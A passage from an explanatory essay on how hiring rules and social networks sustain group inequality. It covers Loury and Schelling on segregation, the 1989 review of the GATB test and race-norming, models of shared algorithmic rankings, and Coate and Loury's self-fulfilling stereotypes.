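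With varied ability, a threshold still exists for small gaps. Suppose one extra percentage point of skilled contacts leads k more people in every hundred to train. A gap between the groups' skill levels then becomes, in the next generation, roughly

k · η · (the present gap)

Any change in the pay for skill affects both groups equally, so it doesn't change the gap between them. If k is 1.5 and η is 0.8, a gap of 2 points grows to 2.4 points and then to 2.9. If η is 0.5, the gap shrinks by a quarter each generation. Small gaps grow when η is above 1/k, which is about 0.67 here. If k is below one, contacts matter too little for small gaps to grow at any level of segregation, so the theory's importance depends on the value of k, which researchers would have to measure.

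Chaudhuri and Sethi (2003), in *Statistical Discrimination with Neighborhood Effects*, find that as long as employers' negative stereotypes persist, more integration raises skills in the disadvantaged group and lowers them in the advantaged group. Beyond a threshold level of integration, the stereotypes can become unsustainable. Gradual integration may therefore meet resistance, before it reaches that threshold, from people who really do lose by it.

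An employer that hires more of group B into skilled jobs gives the next generation of group B more skilled people to learn from. If colleagues become friends, η also falls. Most of the benefit goes to people who are too young to apply now, and many of them will later work elsewhere, so a firm that considers only its own returns has little reason to provide it.

### Separation that nobody wanted

The model takes η as given. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling showed how mild preferences can produce a high degree of separation. Loury describes Schelling's simplest case, in which everyone wants to live where their own group is the majority. Two groups can't both be the majority in the same neighbourhood, so only complete separation satisfies everyone.

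Even weaker preferences can produce segregation. Imagine a street with 50 households from group A and 50 from group B. One group A household will stay as long as its group makes up at least 1% of the street, the next needs 2%, and so on up to one that needs 50%. At first they are all content. Then the most tolerant household moves away for a job, and a group B household takes its place. Group A's share is now 49%, so the household that needs 50% leaves. If another group B household replaces it, the share falls to 48%, and the household that needs 49% leaves too. This continues until nobody from group A is left, although none of them objected to an evenly mixed street. A firm's staff could become segregated in the same way if people leave when too few colleagues are like them.

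A city or workplace can become segregated without anyone there wanting segregation, but Schelling's result doesn't show that American segregation came about this way. Anderson reports that most Black Americans prefer integrated neighbourhoods, while most white Americans want no more than a token number of Black neighbours, which is a much stronger preference than Schelling's model needs to produce segregation.

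His result makes it harder to find someone to blame, but Loury responds that separation can have morally disturbing consequences even when it comes from ordinary choices in a market without discrimination.

### Who has to do the integrating?

Integrating housing has often meant asking Black families to move to white neighbourhoods. The philosopher Tommie Shelby objects to making this a duty for people already harmed by injustice. He reviewed Anderson's book in *Integration, Inequality, and Imperatives of Justice* (2014) and developed his own position in *Dark Ghettos* (2016). Shrage (2020), in *Rethinking the Integration Paradigm of Racial Justice*, reports that Shelby denies that corrective justice, which repairs past wrongs, requires residential integration. He also criticises reformers who treat the structure of society as fixed, as doctors do human anatomy, and try only to relieve the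 burdens of the poor. On his view, a Black family that prefers Black neighbours, or would rather not live among hostile ones, violates no duty.

Shrage traces part of this criticism to the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought integration programmes helped only a few people at a time and could isolate them from their sources of solidarity. Matthew, in *Racial Integration and Devaluation*, goes further and argues that Black people should reject integration to protect themselves, because it would lead them to absorb more of other people's low opinion of them. Madva, in *Integration, Community, and the Medical Model of Social Injustice*, favours a position closer to Shelby's than to Anderson's but thinks many of Shelby's criticisms of integration are misguided.

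The objection is weaker for jobs than for homes. An employer that widens its hiring only asks people to apply, and they can work in a mixed firm while living wherever they like. But the first few group B workers in an unfriendly firm may suffer much as the first family on an unfriendly street would. If a firm hires two people from group B and ignores how their colleagues treat them, those two workers bear the burden that Shelby says they shouldn't have to bear.

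### Free association

People also have a right to choose their friends. Loury distinguishes discrimination in contract, such as refusing someone a job or a loan, from discrimination in contact, such as choosing friends and spouses by race. The law can forbid the first, but in a free society it must largely leave the second alone. He concedes that a government neither can nor should equalise everyone's access to social networks. Anderson, too, wants private ties to be voluntary.

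This concession weakens both of their positions, because contact alone sustains the gap in the model. Even if a country abolished all discrimination in contract, the groups might never become equal. Loury concludes that policy should deal with the unequal consequences of people's networks, since it can't rearrange the networks.

Referral hiring falls between contracts and private relationships, since the firm hires someone it met through a worker's private contacts. The firm can advertise every vacancy without telling anyone whom to befriend. It would lose some of what its workers know about the people they recommend, but people would keep most of the freedom that matters in friendship and marriage.

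Bringing people together doesn't ensure that they become friends, either. *Social capital II*, which uses social network data, finds that poorer Americans befriend richer people in their ZIP code 17% less often than expected from the number of richer people there. In religious groups, they befriend richer members slightly more often than expected. The figures concern class rather than race, and part of the shortfall may come from segregation within ZIP codes. Still, a firm that counts only how many people it hires from each group could easily overestimate how far it has lowered η.

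### Resources instead of integration

Young held that segregation is wrong because of the material disadvantage it creates, not because of the separation itself. If so, a government could leave people where they are and send money, good schools and jobs. Shelby demands more, including full employment, meaningful work and the abolition of class stratification, according to *Articulated Darkness* (Dawson, 2019). Anderson, however, said in a lecture reported in *CRSP lecturer* (University Times) that neither equal investment in segregated schools and neighbourhoods nor a focus on ending poverty would bring racial justice without integration.

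The simple version of the model supports Young's position. In the first row of the table, a grant of $1,000 would cut the cost of training in group B from $10,800 to $9,800, so all its young people would train. The next generation would have only skilled contacts and would pay $4,000 for training, so it would not need a grant. One generation of grants would close the gap permanently, even with η still at 0.6.

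The version with varied ability gives her argument less support. If only some people in each group train and η is above the threshold, grants can make the groups equal, but any small setback to group B starts to grow once the grants stop. The government would have to keep paying or reduce segregation. Whether money can replace integration therefore depends partly on how strongly contacts affect training, which neither side can settle by philosophical argument.

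Sethi and Somanathan (2004), in *Inequality and Segregation*, give a reason to doubt that segregation will fade by itself as incomes become more equal. In their model, people care about both the wealth and the racial make-up of a neighbourhood, and in cities with a large minority population, segregation can remain extreme or even rise as inequality falls. One possible reason is that a larger Black middle class makes it easier to find a neighbourhood that is both well-off and mostly Black. Young could accept this and reply that such separation does much less harm.

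Loury's preferred remedy is closer to the grant than to a lower cut-off. He calls it developmental affirmative action, and his examples include summer workshops in science, management advice for new Black-owned firms, and university places for students who first reach the normal standard at a community college. Only one group gets the help, but it is temporary, and everyone then competes under the same rule. He prefers this partly because a lower cut-off can hurt the reputation of everyone hired from group B, and outsiders will also think less of those who failed even the lower one. Only the members of group B whom the lower cut-off lets in gain from it.

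In *The Bias Narrative vs. the Development Narrative* (2021), his testimony to a US Senate committee, Loury again stressed how people develop their abilities, and he expressed reservations about pursuing "racial equity". Someone can therefore accept his whole account of why group inequality lasts and still want employers to use a single cut-off. That position is easier to defend when people train mainly before they apply than when they learn a skill mostly by doing the job, because in the second case the employer has to hire people in order to train them.

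## Do one employer's gains add up across an economy?

In the 1980s the US government tried to get employers across a large part of the labour market to hire the applicants predicted to perform best. The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supports state offices that refer jobseekers to employers with vacancies. It had a decades-old test of cognitive, perceptual and motor skills, the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), but state offices had seldom used it to decide whom to refer. The service now wanted them to test applicants for nearly every kind of job and refer the top scorers first. Promoters of the plan often quoted the psychologist John Hunter's estimate that the test could raise the output of employers using the service by $79.36 billion a year.

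### How Hunter reached $80 billion

A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the estimate in 1989. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Economic Claims* explains that Hunter used a formula meant for a single employer. The yearly gain per worker from hiring in order of test score, compared with hiring at random, is

G = r · s · A

where r is the correlation between test scores and output, s is the standard deviation of output among applicants, and A is the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

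Hunter put r at 0.5 and s at 40% of average wages. An informal enquiry suggested that the service had jobs for about one applicant in ten, and the top tenth of scorers average 1.76. Multiplying r, s and 1.76 gives a gain of 35% of wages. The service placed 4 million people in 1980, in jobs that paid about $16,000 a year. The average American job lasted 3.6 years, so the people placed would earn about $230 billion over that time, and 35% of that is about $80 billion.

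The committee thought all of Hunter's main inputs too high.

| | Hunter | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output (r) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Spread of output (s) | 40% of wages | 20% of wages |
| Average score of those hired (A) | 1.76 | 1.40 or 0.20 |
| Years of benefit | 3.6 | 3 |
| Total gain | $80 billion | $10.75 billion or $1.5 billion |

Hunter credited the test with its full correlation with output, as if employers would otherwise choose at random. If an employer's interviews already have a correlation of 0.1 with output, and adding the test raises this to 0.3, the test contributes only 0.2. His figure for the spread of output relied partly on budget analysts and computer programmers, whom the service rarely placed. Six studies of more typical jobs gave an average spread of 16%. The service had jobs for about one applicant in six, not the one in ten he assumed, and savings in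 later years are worth less than savings today. No one knew how well the test predicted output, because most studies had compared scores with supervisors' ratings.

### Where the rejected workers go

The committee's lowest figure, $1.5 billion, allows for what happens to the people whom employers reject. Hunter's calculation leaves out the output of the nine in ten applicants who are rejected, although many of them already had jobs or found work another way. If nine in ten of all applicants end up in work, the average score of those working is only 0.20 and the gain falls to 0.8% of wages.

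Even this would not be a gain for the whole country. The test helps an employer hire better workers but doesn't create any, so, as the committee said, one firm gains at the expense of others, which are left with worse workers.

Suppose ten employers of equal size employ everybody between them. If one hires the top tenth of scorers, its output rises by 35% of wages on Hunter's figures. The other nine are left with workforces that score slightly below average, and each loses 3.9% of wages in output, which cancels the gain. If all ten start using the test, they compete for the same top scorers, and total output still doesn't change.

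Reassigning workers among jobs can raise total output only if ability matters more in some jobs than in others, which is Becker's condition. Suppose scoring one standard deviation higher on a test adds $8,000 a year to a worker's output in a tenth of jobs and $2,000 in the rest. Putting the top tenth of scorers in the first kind of job, instead of assigning people at random, would raise output by about $1,050 a year per worker, averaged across the workforce. If the higher score added $2,000 in every job, reassigning workers would not change total output.

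Hunter and his colleague Frank Schmidt had separately estimated the gain for the whole economy at between $13 billion and $153 billion. The committee was more interested in their models of job matching, which place the highest scorers in management and the professions, then fill skilled trades, clerical work and unskilled work. On Hunter and Schmidt's assumptions, such matching would raise national output by 1.7% to 8.1%. With the committee's preferred inputs, the gain was 1.1% to 2.1%, or about 1% after allowing for the fact that people already don't choose jobs at random.

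A gain of 1% would have been worth $45 billion in 1987, far more than the committee's figures for the Employment Service alone. But every employer in the country would have to use tests in the best possible way to achieve it. The models also assume that ability matters more in better-paid jobs, which the committee found plausible but supported by very few studies. The committee concluded that nobody could give a realistic dollar figure for the national gain. The GATB dispute therefore discredits the practice of adding up employers' gains, but doesn't refute the case for better matching.

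### Ranking applicants within their own group

The service expected employers to avoid the test because of its adverse impact. Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. According to Gottfredson's critical 1994 history, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, the service decided in 1980 to rank applicants only against others in their own group (Black, Hispanic or other). For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. State offices then referred applicants in order of percentile.

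In effect, each group had its own cut-off, as under the planner's rule with welfare weights. But Gottfredson writes that applicants never knew this and few employers understood it. When the Justice Department found out, it threatened to sue for reverse discrimination. In 1986 the service agreed not to extend the system until the committee had reviewed it.

The committee supported adjusting the scores. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* compares two ideas of fairness, using the test scores and supervisor ratings for 136 carpenters.

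| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who passed the test, share who worked poorly | 13% | 38% |
| Of those who failed the test, share who worked well | 50% | 25% |
| Of the good workers, share who failed the test | 15% | 50% |
| Of the poor workers, share who passed the test | 45% | 17% |

The first two rows show how well the test predicted performance. If the supervisors' ratings were right, the test made Black carpenters look better than they were, so it was unfair to white carpenters. The last two rows group carpenters by how well they worked. Half of the good Black carpenters failed the test, compared with 15% of the good white ones, so by this standard it was unfair to Black carpenters. No test can be fair in both senses unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same pattern of scores and performance.

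The committee thought that errors in the test shouldn't fall most heavily on groups that already suffered from discrimination. It also found that employers would lose little if scores were adjusted. In one of its calculations, offices referred the top 20% of majority applicants. They would refer only 4% of minority applicants if they ranked everyone by raw score, but 20% if they ranked applicants within each group. Ranking within groups lowered the correlation between the score used and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20. An employer's gain from the test is proportional to that correlation, so it would fall by about a tenth. If the test overstated minority applicants' performance, as some data suggested, the gain would fall by about a fifth.

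The committee's argument about the wider economy suggests that the national cost would be even smaller, because when one employer misses a high scorer, another will usually hire that person.

The committee called it deceptive to give applicants these percentiles without explaining them. It proposed telling employers which group a percentile referred to and giving each applicant's chance of being an above-average worker. If test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, somebody at the 16th percentile of all test-takers has a 38% chance, and somebody at the 84th has a 62% chance. The committee also suggested that offices refer everyone who qualified under either ranking and let the employer choose.

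Many psychologists attacked the report. Gottfredson argues that the committee presented a political preference as science. Low scorers of every race suffer from the test's errors, but only Black and Hispanic applicants would get extra points. Most of the benefit would go to the highest scorers in those groups, not to good workers who had done badly on the test. This is a strong objection to the committee's reasoning, because the committee wanted to help people whom the test had misjudged. But it doesn't show that the adjustment greatly reduced job performance. On that point, Gottfredson argues that the committee understated how well the test predicts performance.

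Politicians settled the matter within two years. In 1990 the Labor Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, announced a two-year moratorium on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) objected that the only fault was in the score adjustment and that Dole was discarding a valid test. The committee's idea of fairness had also entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. Gottfredson reports that the sponsors of the next bill, who were struggling to deny that it would impose quotas, agreed to ban score adjustments based on race, sex or ethnicity. Both parties supported the ban, which became part of the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

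The test remained in use after the adjustment ended. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* reported in December 1991 that about 30 state agencies used it to test some 600,000 people a year. A later review, the National Academies' *Developing New Norms*, expressed doubt that small changes to the test could both improve its predictions and reduce its adverse impact.

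### Two firms and one ranking

If the service had succeeded, employers across the country would have ranked applicants with the same test and made the same mistakes. This is a second reason their gains might not add up. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a ranking that each of two firms prefers can leave them worse off when both use it.

For example, suppose two firms have one vacancy each, and three candidates would produce $100,000, $50,000 and nothing. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluator or buy a ranking that its rival can also buy. The evaluators make mistakes independently of each other. With an evaluator, each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. With the shared ranking, each extra pair divides the likelihood by 2.15. An evaluator therefore puts the best candidate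 first 57.1% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the shared ranking.

The table gives the average output of a firm's hire, before it knows whether it will hire first or second.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $62,075 | $61,525 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | $63,605 | $61,652 |

A firm gets a better worker on average by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. So both firms use it and get $61,652 each, less than the $62,075 each would get if both kept their evaluators.

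The loss comes from the second hire. The first firm to hire gains about $1,900 from the more accurate ranking. The second has to take the runner-up on the same list, who produces $50,000 on average, no more than a candidate picked at random from the original three. If both firms had used their own evaluators, the second firm's hire would have produced about $52,700 on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver has a reason to use it.

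The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since a more accurate rival is more likely to have taken the best person. If both conditions hold, for any evaluator there is some more accurate shared ranking that leaves the firms worse off in total.

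The conditions always hold for the kind of ranking in the example, but not for every kind. Another standard model builds a ranking by drawing names one at a time, with better candidates more likely to be drawn next. In that model, the second firm does equally well with an independent ranking or an equally accurate shared one, so the paradox never occurs. With 15 candidates and a certain pattern of errors, the second firm can even do better by using its rival's ranking.

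The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. In one case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the firms lose about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The paradox also occurs only when the shared ranking is just slightly better than the alternative. In the example above, it disappears once the shared ranking puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time.

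### Many firms and independent mistakes

The advantage of separate judgements can be much larger when there are many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market with a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. With perfect information, all firms would agree on the best applicants, but each sees only an applicant's true value v plus an error X. Applicants have their own preferences among firms and accept the best offer they get.

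In this model every firm ends up with the same cut-off. If firms share one estimate, an applicant gets a job when

v + X > P

where P is the cut-off that fills all the jobs. If m firms make separate estimates, the applicant needs only one of them to be high enough, so the condition becomes

v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > P′

The cut-off P′ is higher than P. With separate estimates, applicants have more chances to meet any given cut-off, so firms must raise it to avoid hiring more people than they have jobs for.

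Peng and Garg prove that, for many common kinds of error, hiring becomes nearly perfect as the number of firms grows if each firm estimates applicants' value separately. Almost everyone above a certain true value gets a job and almost no one below it does, even if each firm judges applicants badly. If the firms share one estimate, hiring is equally inaccurate however many firms there are.

This happens because an applicant's highest score becomes a reliable guide to ability. Suppose errors are spread evenly over a range of one point, and one applicant is 0.2 points better than another. A single firm will rank them in the wrong order 32% of the time. If ten firms each score both applicants, the weaker one's highest score is above the stronger one's less than 5% of the time. With many scores, each applicant will probably get at least one with an error close to the maximum, so the gap between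 their highest scores mainly reflects the difference in ability.

The result depends on how often firms make very large errors. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove that when extreme errors are common enough, separate judgements have the opposite effect, and hiring becomes completely random as the number of firms grows. The cut-off rises so high that only applicants whom a firm enormously overestimates can clear it, and a good applicant is hardly more likely than a bad one to be overestimated that much. Both results hold regardless of which employers applicants prefer. For errors between the two extremes, adding firms may make little difference.

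An employer therefore needs to know how often its competitors make large errors, as well as how accurate they are on average. Occasionally overrating an unsuitable applicant by a wide margin does more damage than frequent small misjudgements, because in a large market some employer will make that mistake and offer the applicant a job.

Separate judgements also have a downside for applicants. In the 2023 model, anyone who clears the shared cut-off gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job. When firms make separate estimates, people often have to accept a job they like less. Because separate rules reward people for sending more applications, firms as a group also find it harder to tell ability from persistence.

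### A limit on the loss

Peng and Garg compare a market in which all firms must share a ranking with one in which none do, but real firms can choose. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) ask how much worse off firms can be when each chooses for itself. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the two-firm theorem.) The price of anarchy is the total value of hires under the best combination of the available rankings, divided by the total in the worst outcome in which no firm wants to change its choice. They prove that it is at most 2 for any number of firms and rankings, so firms that choose selfishly together get at least half the value they could achieve by coordinating.

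The proof divides the people hired under the best combination into two groups. The first group contains those whom a firm misses in the selfish outcome because an earlier firm has already hired them. If this group accounts for at least half the value of the best combination, the selfish outcome is also worth at least half, because everyone in the group has a job there too. Otherwise, more than half the value comes from the second group, who would still be available. Each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best combination and, on average, hire somebody at least as good as the people in that group. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

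The theorem assumes that each firm hires one person, that a candidate has the same value to every firm, and that this value is never negative. Errors in different rankings must also be independent. Finally, whichever two positions a pair of candidates holds in a ranking, the better candidate must be at least as likely to be in the higher position as in the lower one.

That last condition is where bias matters. If rankings can break it without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. For milder bias, the ceiling is

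1 + 1 / (1 − δ)²

where δ measures how far the rankings favour the worse candidate. If the correct order of two candidates can be as little as 80% as likely as the wrong one, δ is 0.2 and the ceiling is about 2.6. So the guarantee is weaker in markets where employers consistently underrate the same people.

Hedden and Raghavan take the theorem to mean that a shared ranking can do only modest harm when firms are free to choose. However, Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to half the total value, which is not modest. In that case, only two of a huge number of candidates are any good, and the ranking that firms prefer reliably puts only one of them near the top. The loss is much smaller in more ordinary cases. In the three-candidate example, the best combination has one firm using the shared ranking and the other its own evaluator. That gives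 an average of $62,565, only 1.5% more than when both firms use the shared ranking.

### One rule made from many

Hedden and Raghavan's more basic reply to the case for variety is that a shared rule can combine the judgements of many separate rules. If Peng and Garg's firms do well because each applicant's highest score is informative, a single algorithm could collect all the scores, rank people by their highest, and hire equally good people. It could often do better by ranking them by their average score, which takes account of every score.

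They test this with simulations of 1,000 candidates. Ability has a standard deviation of 1, and each firm's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms take turns to hire one person each. In the other, each firm has ten jobs and candidates choose among offers. The combined rule hired the best people in both versions. Separate rules did almost as well, and an ordinary shared rule with a single estimate for each candidate did noticeably worse.

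This shows that the harm in the earlier models comes from throwing information away, not from firms agreeing. But the combined rule needs separate judgements, and somebody has to pay for them. One firm might give a personality test while another studies candidates' social media. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a central designer may not find it worthwhile to do both. They expect competition to help, because a firm that finds good people whom the shared rule has missed can hire them without having to outbid other firms. That gives it a reason to look for new information, but also a reason not to share what it learns with rivals. Information that isn't shared can't be included in the combined rule.

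Variety is also worth less if employers often make the same mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Like Creel and Hellman, they expect rival algorithms to share errors too. If 25 firms make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the correlation between any two firms' errors is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average error is about 0.36, and adding more firms cannot bring it below 0.35. Correlated errors therefore weaken the case both for separate rules and for combining them.

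### The people left over

The models make different assumptions about errors, but all of them hold the number of jobs fixed.

| Model | Errors | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Two-firm theorem | Independent between evaluators, identical for firms that share a ranking | One at each of two firms |
| Large market | Either independent between firms or identical for all | Fixed total, fewer than the number of applicants |
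| Price of anarchy | Independent between rankings, with the better candidate at least as likely to rank higher | One at each firm |
| Combined rule | Independent and normally distributed | One or ten at each firm, with 1,000 candidates |

None of these models can show whether a shared rule raises unemployment. They measure the quality of the people firms hire and assign no value to those left without a job. The committee objected to Hunter's $80 billion estimate for the same reason. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if there are as many firms as candidates, everyone gets a job and the total value is the same whichever rankings the firms use.

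In the example with three candidates, the two firms together lose about $850 by sharing a ranking. Society loses that much only if the third candidate would produce nothing elsewhere. If that person finds another job in which ability matters half as much, the loss is about $420, because the other job uses some of the talent that the two firms miss. If ability matters equally in every job, society loses nothing.

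The same reasoning implies a smaller benefit from a better test. Defenders of the GATB and critics of shared algorithms therefore both need to know how much more ability matters in selective employers' jobs than in the jobs rejected applicants end up doing. The committee found very little evidence on this in 1989, and the later models do not estimate it.

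## Can a hiring rule create the differences it acts on?

A hiring rule can help create the skill gap it responds to, or leave employers believing in a gap that doesn't exist. This is because people decide how much to train partly based on the jobs they expect to get, and employers judge a group partly by the members they have already hired. Models of shared rankings, by contrast, take applicants' abilities as given.

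### A belief that comes true

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, start with two groups that are identical in every way that matters for work. Training costs vary from person to person but have the same distribution in both groups, and the test is equally accurate for both. (In Lundberg and Startz's model, the test is noisier for one group.) Employers can give each worker an ordinary job or a better one that only trained workers do well. They see a worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has trained.

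Suppose an employer thinks that a share π of a group has trained. After seeing a worker's test result, it works out the probability p that this worker has trained, and offers the better job if

p · x_q ≥ (1 − p) · x_u

where x_q is the firm's gain from placing a trained worker in that job and x_u is its loss from placing an untrained one. The same result gives a lower p when π is lower, so employers set a higher cut-off for a group they think less of.

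Workers choose whether to train before they meet an employer. Let ω be what the better job is worth to them, and let F_u(s) and F_q(s) be the shares of untrained and trained workers who score below a cut-off s. Training is then worth

β(s) = ω · [F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

which is the value of the job multiplied by how much training improves the chance of getting it. It is worth nothing if everybody gets the job or if nobody does, and most at some cut-off in between. If G(c) is the share of the group whose training would cost c or less, then the share who train is G(β(s)). Employers' belief is in equilibrium when the cut-off they choose because of it, s(π), leads exactly that share to train:

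π = G(β(s(π)))

This equation can have several solutions. Employers can then believe different things about two identical groups and be right about both.

For example, suppose a firm gains $10,000 by giving the better job to a trained worker and loses $30,000 by giving it to an untrained one, so it needs to be at least 75% sure that a worker is trained. The better job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000. Trained workers pass the test 40% of the time and get an unclear result 60%, while untrained workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result 20%.

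Employers expect 80% of group A to have trained, so a group A worker with an unclear result is 92% likely to be trained and gets the job. Training raises a group A worker's chance of the job from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth $8,000, and the 80% of the group who can train for less than that do so. Employers expect only 40% of group B to have trained, so a group B worker with an unclear result is 67% likely to be trained, which isn't enough to get the job. Training raises a group B worker's chance of the job from zero to 40%. That increase is worth $4,000, and only 40% of the group can train for less than that, so 40% train.

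This belief is true, so better data would not correct it, and an accurate prediction of success that used group membership would reproduce it. Employers also lose, earning an average of $1,600 from each group B worker they test, compared with $6,800 from each group A worker. But no single firm can change this by lowering its cut-off, because workers train before they know which firm they will meet.

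Fang and Moro call this a coordination failure. Neither group's outcome depends on the other's, so group A would lose nothing if group B reached the better equilibrium. The groups do affect each other in a model by Moro and Norman, which Fang and Moro also describe, where firms need both kinds of work and pay adjusts to supply. When more of one group trains, the other group gains less from training, so the groups tend to specialise and the better-placed group could lose if the other caught up.

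### When a quota removes the stereotype

Coate and Loury then suppose that the government makes employers give the better job to the same share of each group. They ask whether this affirmative action would change employers' beliefs enough that it would no longer be needed.

The answer depends on how the share of a group that gets the better job changes with the cut-off. A higher cut-off excludes more people, but it may also lead more people to train. If the first effect is always larger, each selection rate corresponds to only one cut-off. Equal rates then require equal cut-offs, so both groups have the same incentive to train and the stereotype disappears. If the government then drops the rule, employers will continue to treat the groups alike. Coate and Loury suggest that this will happen if the test is a fairly weak indicator of who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for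 the average worker even when the incentive is strongest.

Neither holds in the example, because only untrained workers fail the test, and the average worker's training costs $5,000 but can be worth $8,000. Two quite different cut-offs can then give the same selection rate.

| | Group A | Group B, no quota | Group B, quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share employers expect to have trained | 80% | 40% | 20% |
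| Workers with an unclear result | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Workers who fail the test | Rejected | Rejected | Three in four accepted |
| What training is worth | $8,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Share who train | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Share who get the better job | 84% | 16% | 84% |

When the quota begins, employers still think that only 40% of group B have trained. To give the better job to 84% of group B, as they do for group A, they have to accept everyone with an unclear result and two in three of those who fail. Training is then worth only $2,667, so the share who train falls to 27%. Employers respond by accepting even more people who fail, and the share who train eventually settles at 20%. Coate and Loury call such an outcome patronising. Members of group B now get the better job at the same rate as members of group A, but employers correctly believe that fewer of them have trained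 than before. If the government removed the quota, employers would go back to rejecting people from group B with unclear results.

This requires group B to be fairly small, below about 19% of workers in the example. Otherwise it would be cheaper for firms to equalise the rates by turning away some of group A. The example also makes the quota extremely expensive, with firms losing an average of $17,200 on each group B worker they test. Real firms would try to avoid such losses, perhaps by training people themselves, which the model doesn't allow.

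Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested both outcomes in a laboratory. Their experiments easily reproduced most features of the outcome in which affirmative action ends the stereotype, but behaviour diverged from what the theory predicts for the patronising outcome. This is some reason to take the first prediction more seriously than the second, though people may behave differently in a laboratory game than over a career.

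The same reasoning applies when group B actually faces higher training costs, for instance because of worse schools. A small preference for group B widens the skill gap if both groups' cut-offs are low enough that making the job easier to get discourages training. The preference narrows the gap if the cut-offs are so high that few people think training is worthwhile. Helping group B always encouraged it to train in Fryer and Loury's model of separate cut-offs, so a planner who relies on that result needs to know which situation applies.

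Coate and Loury find it safer to pay workers than to pay or oblige employers. In the example, suppose the government also gives $3,000 to each group B worker who gets the better job. Training is then worth $5,200 even with the high cut-off, so 52% train. With that many trained, employers start accepting unclear results, which makes training worth more than it costs anyone in the group. The government can then withdraw the money, and 80% of the group will still train.

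Paying employers a little over $3,333 for each group B worker in the better job would also end the stereotype in this example. But if the payment exceeded $30,000, employers would accept everyone and nobody in group B would train. In some versions of the model, no payment to employers can end the stereotype. A payment to workers fails in one case, when employers accept nobody from group B, because a reward for getting the job doesn't motivate people who expect never to get it. Coate and Loury think only affirmative action could make progress in that case.

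### Learning only from those hired

Employers in Coate and Loury's model know how many people in each group have trained. Real employers have to find this out, and they see only how well the people they hire perform. If they hire few people from a group, they learn little about that group, and a poor early impression may last.

Exploration means choosing a candidate partly to learn about a group of candidates the employer knows little about. The usual mathematical model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to those that have paid out. In hiring, the machines are groups of candidates, and a payout is a successful hire.

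Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, chooses each group as often as it is believed to be the best. An employer using it might start with a belief called Beta(1,1) about each group, which means that every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After S successes and F failures with a group, the belief becomes Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), with an average of

(1 + S) / (2 + S + F)

For each vacancy, the employer randomly draws a possible success rate for each group from its beliefs about that group, then hires from the group with the highest draw.

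Suppose there are four groups, and the employer has hired n people from one of them, all successfully, and nobody from the others. The tried group's draw has density (n + 1)xⁿ at x, and the other three draws are all below x with probability x³. Integrating the product from 0 to 1 gives the chance that the employer chooses the same group again, (n + 1) / (n + 4).

| Record with one group | Estimated success rate | Chance of choosing it next | Chance of choosing each untried group |
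|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 success | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 successes | 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 9 successes | 91% | 77% | 8% |
| 1 failure | 33% | 10% | 30% |

Now suppose that every group in fact succeeds 90% of the time. The first hire will probably go well, and the employer will then probably return to that group. After nine successes, it has a good estimate for that group but still estimates the other three groups' success rate at 50%. This mistake harms only the people it doesn't hire, and the employer can't detect it from its own results, because it can expect 36 successes in 40 hires whichever group it favours.

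Bai et al. (2022) ran 50 simulations of this kind in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, each with four groups and 40 choices. The simulated hirers concentrated on one group and underestimated the rest. When the true success rates were instead 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, the hirers found the best group and were right about most of the others. So the method is a reasonable way to make decisions, but it stops sampling other groups when doing so has little to offer the decision-maker.

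Its preferences also weaken with time. Once the employer has made a hundred hires from its favourite group, it knows the success rate is close to 90%. A draw for an untried group will beat that about one time in ten, so the employer will eventually try the others. Forty choices are too few for this to have much effect, but a firm that hires thousands of people would have many chances to try other groups.

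### People playing the same game

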